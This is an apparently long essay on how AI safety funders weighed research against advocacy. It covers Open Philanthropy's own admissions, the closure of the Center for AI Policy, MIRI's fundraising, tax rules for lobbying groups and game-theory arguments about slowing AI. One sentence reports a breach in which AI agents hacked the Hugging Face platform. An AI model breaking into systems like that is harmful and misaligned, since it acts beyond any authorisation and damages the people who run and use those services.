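- **Around the end of 2023, on advocacy.** The staff member who named the two advocacy grants wrote that it had "taken us a while to acquire the staff capacity" to understand such opportunities and begin funding them. This concedes slow hiring. The writer thought it far from clear that people doing policy research, or working directly with officials in Brussels, should have done public communication instead.
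- **March 2025, on technical research.** Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, said that the rate of spending on technical safety, roughly $50 million committed in 2024, "was too slow". Open Philanthropy had had trouble hiring senior people and had been disappointed by earlier grants. Berger thought it had then failed to notice quickly enough that better AI models were making the research more productive.
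- **March 2025, on security.** In the same review, Berger wrote that the organisation had probably been too slow to hire staff for information security, which includes preventing the theft of AI models. It had recognised early that the subject was important, but nobody had clearly been in charge of it.
- **October 2025, on relying on one funder.** Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) repeats the admission about technical research and adds that there were times when the staff wished other funders had made different bets from theirs. It invites new donors to correct the organisation's "blind spots".
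- **March 2026, on forecasts.** Berger wrote in his annual letter that people who expected human-level AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

Only the first of these is about advocacy, and it comes from an employee speaking personally. The last may matter more to the debate than Berger suggested. If powerful AI is coming soon, slowly building credibility and expertise is a worse plan, and there is less time to change public opinion. But Berger was describing his own forecasts. He spent most of his career there on global health and other causes, and was at first sceptical of his colleagues' work on AI. His admission doesn't show that the people who chose the AI grants made the same mistake. In 2016 his co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that within 20 years AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which was bold at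 the time.

When Berger discussed policy in March 2025, he wondered whether safety advocates had made "avoidable oversteps" that contributed to a backlash against regulation, which was nearly the opposite of the worry held by the funder's critics. He pointed out that the original version of California's AI safety bill had mobilised some influential opponents. The previous year had been disappointing. The state's governor had vetoed the bill, and the Senate forums of 2023, one of which Bourgon had attended, had not led to any meaningful legislation. A vocal and well-organised lobby against safety regulation had also appeared, and it was stronger than Berger had expected.

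Berger said it was hard to know how much of the opposition would have arisen anyway, given the money at stake. He also asked whether the safety community could have prepared better for a fight. Someone who wanted more lobbying could take that question as support, since hiring experienced lobbyists is one way to prepare, but Berger did not say that Open Philanthropy should have paid for more of them.

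In the same review, he said the organisation should do more to tell its own story and help its grantees with communications. He announced that two senior communications officers and a director of government relations would probably start within about a month. By the second half of 2026, the organisation had also appointed its first managing director of public policy, Caleb Watney.

### The defence of the early grants

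Berger defends the earlier approach by arguing that small investments in people and institutions grew into something large. His best example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford that later became MATS. MATS started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient Giving reported that by 2026 the programme was running several cohorts a year of around 100 people. By MATS's own count, more than 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

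That is impressive growth, and a job in AI safety is a step towards reducing the risk, but the number of jobs doesn't measure how much anyone has reduced it. Some alumni work for the companies building AI. Berger also disclosed that his wife had recently joined the programme's staff.

A more direct example came in 2026. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two main outside groups to analyse a July breach in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for software developers. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start and had given $36 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that the early AI bets had "aged really well", and that philanthropy could build expertise before governments were ready to regulate, so regulators could then hire the experts.

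Open Philanthropy also claims some credit for public awareness. Its review of 2023 noted that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, was one of its grantees, so its money supported at least one event that brought the danger into mainstream news. However, the statement endorsed no particular policy, which was consistent with Open Philanthropy's doubts about regulation.

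These successes are good evidence that the research and training grants were worth making, but weaker evidence that advocacy should have waited. In 2021 Muehlhauser had said that the funder had more money than good opportunities, so it might have been able to pay for both. But it lacked agreement about which policies to support and staff who could judge advocacy proposals. A defender of the old approach therefore needs to show that earlier advocacy would have done little good or some harm.

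Coefficient Giving acted quickly on its regret about technical research. By its own account, it published a detailed call for proposals, simplified grant approval, and raised its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These sums exclude its governance spending, so they don't show how much its support for advocacy grew.

### Good Ventures and conservative groups

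Uncertainty about policy limited the grants, and so did Open Philanthropy's dependence on Good Ventures, which could turn down its recommendations. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Berger apologised to the grantees who lost support and called the field's reliance on one funder "a structural risk".

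Moskovitz explained the decision in a long online discussion. He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations, and said energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money. He also felt responsible for what his grants led to, even when other people made the later decisions. For example, he said people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because Good Ventures had once funded a group that later backed Boudin. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin himself. He hoped other donors would take over the areas he was leaving.

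Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, made a more specific complaint about AI policy. From what he had heard, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was active in Democratic politics. Habryka argued that this would push AI safety into one political camp, because organisations that depended on the money would avoid working with Republicans for fear of losing it. He added that the funder was reluctant to say openly where the limits lay, so people had to guess.

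Habryka warned readers that he was partly speculating, and he had a stake in the matter, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding much of his organisation's work. But Muehlhauser confirmed part of the complaint around the end of 2024, shortly before Republicans took control of the White House and both houses of Congress. He said Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and much narrower than Habryka had claimed. Good Ventures already paid for plenty of work that involved Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place people with technical knowledge in government, and Open Philanthropy regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors.

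Muehlhauser also denied that the limits had much practical effect. His team had spent years looking for right-of-centre groups that could reduce catastrophic risks from AI and had found only a few that met its standard. He said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for more such groups, but that good opportunities were scarce.

Habryka answered that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do such work, partly because of the funder's earlier choices. If conservatives believe that the field's largest donor won't support them, fewer will found organisations or apply for grants, and a grantmaker will see very few good proposals. Both could be right, since Habryka's account would explain why Muehlhauser's team had more money than suitable applicants. Muehlhauser's figures can't settle whether Habryka is right, because they include only the opportunities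 his team found.

They also disagreed about how much other donors could make up for the limits. Habryka thought Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, though he allowed that the share might be much lower in AI policy. Muehlhauser rejected the figure, particularly for his own team. Berger put other donors' share across all causes at about 15% in 2024, which leaves about 85% for Good Ventures, somewhat less than Habryka had estimated. Neither man published a breakdown for AI policy.

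On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy projects, case by case. He did not think this was a huge change, since Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was working more with other donors anyway. But the next day Open Philanthropy told prospective donors that some conservative groups capable of "influential and helpful work" might still not suit Good Ventures.

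In its appeal to new donors, the organisation gave another reason to involve more funders, which was that the source of a group's money matters in politics. A conservative group gains credibility from conservative donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones. The organisation estimated that it could usually point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was funding in AI safety. The limits on conservative work were only one of several reasons it gave for the gap. Still, by its own estimate, valuable work was underfunded, including some in policy.

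Good Ventures' restrictions were distinct from the wider political restraint. The restrictions affected which political allies the field could pay, while Muehlhauser's 2020 argument applied to advocacy from any party. Even if Good Ventures had removed the restrictions, Open Philanthropy would still have had to work out which laws to support.

### New money for MIRI

At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had not needed one sooner because of large gifts in 2020 and 2021, when it was still mainly a research organisation. MIRI (2025) told supporters that it did not know how many past funders would also back its new work on communications and governance.

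MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and finish the year with $10 million in reserve. Its middle estimate for 2026 spending was $8 million, and it wanted two years' worth of spending on hand, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, 57% of its target. Individual donors gave $1.8 million, and the fund paid its full $1.6 million. More than two-thirds of the individual donations arrived on or after 25 December. MIRI called it the largest fundraiser in its history and had warned in advance that the target was ambitious. It said a fall in cryptocurrency prices might have reduced giving from some of its usual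 supporters.

About 350 people gave. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the individual donations, and 195 new donors supplied the rest. So a good number of MIRI's old supporters were willing to pay for public warning and policy work. The figures leave out former donors who gave nothing, so they can't show how many people the change of strategy put off.

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million, which carried MIRI past its original $6 million fundraising target. Shortly afterwards Moskovitz gave $10 million, more than MIRI's middle estimate of its spending for the year. MIRI said the fundraiser and these two gifts together had roughly tripled its reserves, and that it could now hire and plan with much more confidence.

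MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name but did not report why he gave. He may have liked the book, the treaty work or MIRI's plans for 2026, or had some other reason, so the gift is not evidence that he thinks Open Philanthropy should have funded public warnings sooner. It does show that he was willing for people to know he supported MIRI, which matters because in 2024 Habryka had listed MIRI among the organisations that could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. MIRI did not mention a recommendation from Coefficient Giving, so the gift reveals little about what the grantmakers there think of MIRI's campaign.

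## Advocates who say research was funded at the expense of lobbying

For years Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could not agree on which AI policies to support, and they had few colleagues who could judge an advocacy group. Some advocates think the disagreement had ended by about 2023, but that the shortage of qualified colleagues kept money away from lobbying long after that. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that pressed Congress for AI safety laws, has made this argument at the greatest length, in seven posts in 2025. The first, *Please Donate to CAIP (Post 1 of 7 on AI Governance)*, appealed for money while CAIP was still open. CAIP had ceased operations by the time the last post appeared in June.

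### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, lists Thomas Larsen as chief executive and Green-Lowe as legislative director, and says the first money came from Lightspeed Grants and private donors. Much of the original team left shortly after the group made its first professional hires that winter. Green-Lowe ended up managing the staff, writing the legislation and, until October 2024, writing all the funding applications. The team didn't reach its full size of ten until January 2025.

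CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act. The bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and allowed a small government office to block a system's release if it found the audit inadequate. It did not ask for a halt. Green-Lowe reported that raising a ban on superintelligence research with congressional staff usually led to "blank stares" and a short meeting.

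Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, such as giving a safety office more power, but none of the bills passed. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to help companies that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are. Green-Lowe took the absence of other endorsers as a sign of how few people were doing this work.

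Most of these figures measure activity. He did not name the offices that accepted the edits because of Washington etiquette, so outsiders cannot check the most impressive claim. A former colleague who wrote about the closure was more cautious about what CAIP had achieved, writing that "we don't really know".

In spring 2025, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) told readers that it would have to shut down unless it received new funding within 30 days. It has since run out of funding, according to a notice on its website. Two activities continue: a network for young campaigners and a confidential service that reviews draft legislation.

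### Why good proposals might go nowhere

Green-Lowe starts from the premise that the expected value of AI governance work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the people promoting them. If P is close to zero, improving the ideas achieves almost nothing.

He thought P was close to zero because legislators' offices knew so little. He estimated that the average congressional staffer had 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. In December 2024 at least five offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, were surprised when he told them that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later a district office director asked him for something explaining what a data centre was, and answering questions like these took no new research.

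He then ranked types of work by how many steps separate them from a change in AI companies' incentives. Passing a law changes incentives directly. Lobbying for the law is one step away, drafting it is two, commenting on somebody's proposal is three, and general theorising is four or more. On this scale MIRI's draft treaty counts as drafting. He thought most AI governance papers were at the far end, and that each relied on other people to carry out the remaining steps, which hardly anyone was doing. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that academics had proposed, often years earlier, and that nobody had since drafted in detail or taken to Congress.

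Some research can be put to use without lobbyists, contrary to the assumption behind the scale. A company can adopt a testing method from a paper, and a regulator can look one up. The Nunn-Lugar programme fits both views, since Ash Carter worked on the research and then on the bill.

If Q is negative in Q × P, more power makes a bad idea do more damage, and Muehlhauser worried in 2020 that this could be true of regulation. Green-Lowe replied that by 2025 the worry was out of date for modest measures. He thought a rule that makes a chief executive get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model was clearly better than no rule. He estimated that CAIP's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion a year. He weighed this against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at a conservative $1 million per life.

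The 0.1% is an assumption, but the result does not depend heavily on it. With his other figures, reducing the chance of such a disaster by one in a million would roughly cover the cost of the policy for a year. But by the same arithmetic, the rules would do more harm than good if they raised that chance by two in a million, say by handing the lead to a less careful country. The case for lobbying therefore depends on some confidence that the rules would reduce the risk, as well as on the stakes. Green-Lowe thought the rules were very unlikely to increase it, and he quoted Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissing companies' threats to leave the United States as "theater".

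He also thought delay was harmful. He estimated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with overwhelming support might produce working regulations by October 2027, after Congress had voted, an agency had hired staff and companies had had time to comply. But no such support existed, and if advocates needed three years to build it, the rules would not start to change companies' behaviour until about 2030. He saw little sense in waiting to become better at politics, because people learn lobbying by doing it.

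A later post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, makes a narrower case, criticizing researchers for treating political will as fixed when they could try to raise it. It estimates that the beliefs of about 100 to 1,000 people will decide the matter. A commenter answering a similar claim doubted that today's best safety practices were good enough to stop looking for better ones, but suspected that a sizable share of researchers outside the top tier should move into advocacy.

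### Counting researchers and advocates

To show that the field was lopsided, Green-Lowe used the websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, to sort their American AI governance staff by job title. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group and government relations and communications staff in the other. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and left out government employees, most professors and everyone in technical alignment.

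He counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Some researchers also talk to officials, so he tested how much that mattered, using rounded figures:

- Suppose 200 researchers each spend 10% of their time on advocacy. That is the equivalent of 20 full-time people.
- Suppose they are half as effective per hour as professionals, who know the staffers and have practised the pitch. The 20 then count as 10 advocates.
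- Taking 20 from the researchers and adding 10 to the advocates leaves about 180 against 65, or 2.8 to 1.

Green-Lowe's other choices also affect the ratio. He excluded CAIP's own ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the adjusted ratio to 2.4 to 1. But he also left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and 64 research posts at three British organisations. Adding Epoch's staff to his original count of researchers gives 4 to 1, and his former colleague thought 5 to 1 more realistic. Green-Lowe kept the list of names semi-private because many people on it valued discretion, and he described some of his classifications as snap judgements. Still, the errors would have to be very large for the field to have more advocates than researchers.

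The right ratio is harder to determine. Green-Lowe compared advocates to carpenters and researchers to surveyors. In his analogy, a crew of 1,000 building houses can use a full-time surveyor, but two people with one year to build should both do carpentry. A surveyor's work helps only the crew on that site, while any number of advocates can use a published paper, for years and in several countries. This difference weakens the analogy, but it also weakens the case for hiring more researchers when a dozen finished proposals are waiting for someone to promote them. To reach equal numbers, about 73 of the 202.5 researchers he counted would have to become advocates.

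The figures for money are rougher. His former colleague found that less than 2% of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy. Allowing for unreported gifts, the colleague was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with AI safety funding gave a best guess of 2.5%, which would be $20 million out of perhaps $800 million in total annual spending. That total includes technical research, which Green-Lowe's staff count leaves out, so the two figures measure different imbalances. A low share also doesn't prove that funders neglected advocacy, because meeting with a staffer costs far less than training and testing AI models.

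### The people who choose the grants

Green-Lowe argued that this happened because researchers were choosing the grants. He examined the public profiles of AI safety grantmakers at five funders that he said supplied the vast majority of the field's money: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and Longview Philanthropy. He counted people as experts in advocacy only if they had worked full-time in politics or government for several years, including in a job that involved persuading others to adopt a political position. He did not count research at a Washington think tank.

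He counted the one person who clearly passed as a full expert, five borderline cases as half an expert each, and ten people with minor experience, such as internships, as 15% of an expert each, for a total of 5 experts (1 + 2.5 + 1.5). A similar count gave him 19 people with academic backgrounds, or 3.8 researchers for every expert.

The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on five borderline cases, each of which he split between the two sides. It would fall to 2.2 if all five were counted as advocates and rise to 8.6 if all five were counted as researchers. Even the lower figure leaves experienced advocates well outnumbered. Some of the borderline cases were vacancies at Longview, and he could not assess the Survival and Flourishing Fund's anonymous advisers. He credited Open Philanthropy with hiring a real political expert in April 2025, shortly after it had decided against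 funding CAIP.

Green-Lowe admitted that he could not know what grantmakers were thinking. The similarity between the two figures, 3.8 and 3.6, is weak evidence that grantmakers' backgrounds shaped their funding, because a field full of researchers would also tend to supply grantmakers who had been researchers. Stronger evidence is the funder's own earlier admission that it had taken a while to hire people who understood advocacy. One defence of the funder was that hiring is hard, outside experts are often less expert than they seem, and it could consult plenty of them when it needed to. Green-Lowe answered that some of those consulted were first-time congressional fellows, and that a grantmaker could ignore an outsider's advice without consequence.

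Another critic, who was comfortable with ordinary political manoeuvring, wrote in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy had tried to "block or restrain" several efforts to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers, usually because it thought the people making them were too inexperienced. The critic named no specific cases, and said that the practice had become less severe and that some of it might have prevented harm.

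Green-Lowe wanted funders to publish scoring systems. For five years he had run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which a programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. One AI safety grantmaker objected that advocates would try to raise their scores by, for instance, holding pointless meetings. Green-Lowe proposed scoring the quality of meetings as well. But he had also written that politics was "poorly suited to delivering measurable results on a fixed schedule", which is a good reason to doubt that points would work as well for lobbying as for homelessness services. He also asked funders to at least tell applicants what they expect, which they could do without a scoring system.

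### Why CAIP ran out of money

In the rejection letters he published, funders cited both doubts about CAIP and a shortage of money. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy and found its lobbying record "better than we initially thought", but doubted its "political aptitudes" and concluded that it did not clear the funder's "especially high bar" for advocacy organisations of its legal type. Open Philanthropy also said the field now had several organisations doing great work and too few donors to fund them all. Longview thought CAIP was doing good work but said AI policy had more promising opportunities than Longview's donors could fund. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had previously supported CAIP, gave a similar reason.

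Green-Lowe acknowledged CAIP's inexperienced founding team and staff turnover, but as context for how much the group had done despite them. His former colleague was blunter, reporting that several people considered hiring too quickly to be CAIP's biggest mistake because it put some employees in the wrong jobs and left gaps in technical expertise. Staff disagreed about the group's direction, and two founding members left early. Green-Lowe, however, recalled recruiting people one or two at a time because the budget was small and uncertain, and taking all of 2024 to build the team.

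The colleague had started writing in the belief that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but dropped that view after talking to people who knew the funders. Few funders refused all support for advocacy. Open Philanthropy had recommended $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a much larger lobbying group, in August 2024, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed several groups. The colleague still complained that funders set the standard too high, because they feared that a clumsy group would waste policymakers' limited attention or turn AI safety into a partisan cause. The colleague thought the fear of partisanship reasonable, but added that nobody consulted had argued that CAIP did more harm than good.

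CAIP's closure is weak evidence of a general bias against lobbying, because funders would have turned it down whether they disliked all lobbying or supported it but thought other groups did it better. When CAIP appealed to the public, one reader warned that large funders often know things they will not publish, so a small donor who rescues a group they have all rejected may be making a mistake.

The shortage of training is better evidence for Green-Lowe's side. His colleague counted more than ten fellowships for people who wanted to do AI safety research and none that led directly into advocacy. In 2026 a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wrote that they had searched for an AI safety job for months and seen only one or two advertised.

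### Dickens's least bad plan

Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes long explanations of his donations, came to support advocacy for a different reason. In *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024), he wrote that alignment research might very well fail to solve the problem before superintelligence arrived, and that policy work looked more promising. He was most hopeful about pressing governments to pause or slow AI development. He gave CAIP $10,000 when it was about to close, though CAIP was not asking for a pause.

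By late 2025 he wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until somebody could prove it safe. He did not expect to get one, but he also did not expect moderate regulation or alignment research to prevent extinction. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. He called campaigning for a ban "a bad plan" but thought every other plan he had heard of was worse. He still supported smaller measures, partly because they could lead to a ban. Monitoring computing power, for example, would make it easier to shut AI systems down later.

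Dickens acknowledged that he had no strong argument for this ranking. He mostly thought that people overrated the alternatives and, to a lesser degree, underrated the chances of a pause. His case for where to donate is stronger because it rests on how little money advocacy receives. Even if research and advocacy were equally promising, an extra dollar would probably do more good in the field with less funding.

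Dickens's favourite recipient in 2025 was PauseAI US, which organises the kind of protests that MIRI leaves to others. It also runs letter-writing campaigns, including one in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation. Dickens had reviewed research on protests and become fairly confident that peaceful ones help, but the good studies covered nationwide movements, and he was less sure about small protests.

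His judgements of particular groups are very unusual. In 2024 he would not have funded the Horizon fellowships, which Good Ventures supports. One reader of *Where I am donating in 2024* told him that their own ranking was negatively correlated with his, but admitted that it rested largely on other people's opinions.

### Moving donations to groups that can lobby

In its letter to CAIP, Open Philanthropy mentioned "less favorable tax treatment" as one reason money for such groups was scarce. Under the US tax code, donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) organisation may lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as its main purpose is social welfare. Gifts to it are not deductible, and many foundations, employer matching schemes and donor-advised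 funds (accounts for money already set aside for charity) cannot or will not give to it.

In 2026 one writer used this difference to argue that individuals should give to 501(c)(4) groups, since the big institutions could not easily do so. The writer calculated the after-tax cost of a gift under new rules, which allow no deduction for donations up to 0.5% of a person's income and cap the benefit at 35% for the highest earners. Someone who earns $5 million and gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $975,000, which saves $341,250 in federal tax and reduces the cost of the gift to $658,750. The donor could give that $658,750 to a lobbying group instead, but the group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no deduction, so giving to a charity has no tax advantage.

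The writer argued that lobbying would pass that test, pointing out that eleven big technology companies had spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had spent $310,000. The comparison exaggerates a real gap, because technology companies also lobby about privacy, competition and copyright, and because it sets eleven of them against one safety group. Anthropic has since given $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. The two sides are also not always separate, since several lobbyists at one firm were working for both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's group in 2024.

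The same writer searched Coefficient Giving's database for 2025, found 158 AI grants, and counted only three for policy work. A reader named five more, each above $1 million, including grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The writer conceded that searching for the word "policy" had been a poor method, but said that all the recipients appeared to be charities, which still left almost nothing for unrestricted lobbying. The writer also accepted another reader's objection that a group's legal form mattered less than its work. MIRI and PauseAI US, for example, are both 501(c)(3) charities that try to change policy.

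Some donors would go further. In a discussion under *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, an adviser estimated that certain gifts to politicians and political action committees, which raise money for election campaigns, were "5x as impactful" as the best 501(c)(4)s. The adviser offered details only in private, to people ready to give at least $20,000, so other readers could not check the estimate.

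Gifts to PACs are public, but a 501(c)(4) can usually keep its donors secret. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises safety advocates for using that secrecy, arguing that voters should know who is trying to influence elections. The criticism is awkward for a movement that demands openness from AI companies, though the article accepts that a hidden donation is much less dangerous than a hidden flaw in a powerful AI system.

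## The case that holding back was reasonable

Defenders of the restraint focus on the harm that earlier lobbying might have done, while Green-Lowe and other advocates focus on what it might have achieved. Scott Alexander made the defenders' case in August 2022, before ChatGPT, when he explained why the AI safety community was not fighting the AI companies. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024), then a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, looked back on two years of advocacy and concluded that much of it may have come too early.

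They and others give four main reasons for restraint: nobody knew which policy would help, governments might make the danger worse, early campaigning would use up credibility and invite partisanship, and the AI companies' cooperation was worth keeping. Grace's essay of December 2022 came between the two. She listed the reasons people had given her for not slowing AI, starting with Alexander's, and argued against most of them.

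### Nobody knew which policy to ask for

Alexander was not against regulation, and he considered several approaches. Safety advocates could join a coalition with campaigners against biased algorithms, anti-technology conservatives, trade unions and civil libertarians worried about surveillance. They could also work with the companies. A rule that let only three big firms research AGI, and only slowly, would please both the firms and the safety community. Alexander disliked this as "a sort-of-libertarian" but was willing to accept it. Limits on the use of personal data might slow AI without attacking anybody directly, and government standards bodies might make safe systems easier to deploy.

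He did not think these ideas amounted to a plan, mainly because American rules do not bind China. Muehlhauser, at Open Philanthropy, similarly could not tell whether tighter regulation would help or hurt.

This is a good reason not to lobby for a particular bill but a weaker reason not to look for one, and Grace focused on the latter. Alignment had no known solution either, yet people in the community had worked on it for a decade and a half. Grace objected that they met "mountainous challenges" in technical work with enthusiasm but treated political difficulty as a reason to stop thinking. Alexander had run into the same objection when he told AI policy people how hard an agreement with China would be. They asked whether it was harder than alignment, and he conceded the point.

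Many of Grace's suggestions needed no legislation. Laboratories could agree in advance on precautions for particular situations, as geneticists did at the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Journals could check a dangerous result and announce that it existed without printing the details, much as Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld nuclear research that might have helped Germany. She gave little evidence that any of these would work for AI. She said she "could go either way" on whether near-term efforts to slow AI were a good idea, though she guessed they were. She wrote that perhaps her strongest view was that people should not hold political and technical work to such different standards of ambition.

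### The arms race

Alexander's main fear was that a campaign would slow the wrong companies. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. OpenAI would probably try whatever safety measures researchers had by then, while Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". Alexander made up the dates and admitted that the answer could change if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, since thirty more years might transform alignment research. His argument therefore depends on how long a campaign would delay superintelligence and how much worse the next developer would be.

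Grace thought people were picturing the wrong game. In an ordinary arms race, as she modelled it, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does. She next supposed that if anybody builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe that costs both players ten units. One player's expected results are:

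| | No chance of catastrophe | 50% chance | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| You build alone | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| Your rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 50%, each player does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, a player loses six units by building and ten by holding back. If the rival holds back, a player loses one unit by building and nothing by holding back. Two players who trust each other can therefore both hold back, and neither gains by cheating.

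With the same payoffs, building alone is worth 9 − 20p, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This falls below zero once p passes 45%. Building when the rival also builds is worth −1 − 10p, which is worse than the −10 from holding back only when p passes 90%. So a player should always build if p is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. In between, a player should build only if the rival does.

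Grace stressed that she had invented the numbers, and the results depend heavily on them. She cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, low enough to make racing the better choice in this game. But extinction is surely worse than losing a race. If each player lost 100 units in a catastrophe, the 45% threshold would fall to about 8%. The 90% threshold would not move, because holding back doesn't prevent the catastrophe when a rival will build anyway.

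The game therefore supports part of each argument. Alexander is right that restraint by one careful company achieves little if its rivals carry on, and Grace is right that the rivals may have no reason to carry on once they understand the danger. She thought spreading good information might be enough, and gave the example that the whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty because hardly anyone wants to eat it.

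A commenter on her essay pointed out that the comparison fails because eating sand has no benefits, while a slightly better AI system usually does, and nobody knows which improvement will be the fatal one. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can take it unless somebody has the power to stop it. This is a strong objection to relying on information alone, but it also supports the international enforcement MIRI later asked for, so it gives little support to people who wanted to stay out of politics.

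Grace built a second model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one of her examples, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival does no safety work, and a player who works only on safety has no chance of winning. The rival gets half the benefit of that player's safety work. She found that the player should still work only on safety, because getting a reckless winner halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning without any safety work. She thought these models were probably not very good, but they still undermine the confident claim that careful people must stay ahead.

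### Could ignorant regulators still help?

People also told Grace that regulators would misunderstand advanced AI and write the wrong rules. She answered that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it work well. Badly designed regulation usually makes many things slower than people hoped, and someone who wants AI in general to slow down can accept that.

In his essay, as relayed by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander also cited the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power, which had "effectively stopped their respective industries". Grace listed human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research among the valuable technologies that people had held back for reasons of safety or ethics. These cases are good evidence that people can slow a profitable technology.

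They are less reassuring about the results. One of her cases is the US Food and Drug Administration's ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s. She said the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban shows that a regulator can stop research for decades, but also that doing so can cause terrible harm, which is close to what the funders feared.

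Critics of a slowdown also warned that rules might slow safety research as much as AI development, or more, in which case the extra time would be worth little. One commenter tentatively guessed that a ban on training runs costing over $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would look for better algorithms instead of scaling up their models. Grace left these possibilities open, writing that several arguments for fast progress were plausible but also plausibly wrong, and that she knew of no decisive analysis.

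Her answer about regulators therefore works best for people who want to stop a broad area of activity. Audits like those in CAIP's bill require officials to judge whether a particular system is safe, which is hard to do if they know little about AI.

### What the companies' goodwill was worth

Alexander described an alliance between AI developers and safety researchers, and thought the case for breaking it was "pretty slim". The companies funded safety teams and gave them access to new models, and they might also cooperate on stopgap measures. He knew of a team trying to get the companies to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had sometimes said he might slow down when superintelligence was close.

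Others expected hostility to spread beyond the companies. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, who thought pushing for regulation would fail and make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". People told her such a push would be "defecting" against friends.

She disliked the word. Most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world, and many agree that the risk is serious, so she thought asking for caution was cooperating with them. She also did not think developers had a moral right to endanger everybody else. If the real worry was that companies would retaliate, she thought people should call it "we might get punished" and stop describing their own preferences as betrayal. She added that most of humanity is outside the AI safety community and has a stake in the outcome. Even if friendships kept the community from campaigning, other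 people could.

This answers the moral charge but not Alexander's practical point. A safety team that loses access to new models loses something useful, whether or not anybody behaved badly. Grace's best reply is that outsiders could campaign instead. The researchers would then keep their access, although somebody would still have to tell the outsiders about the danger.

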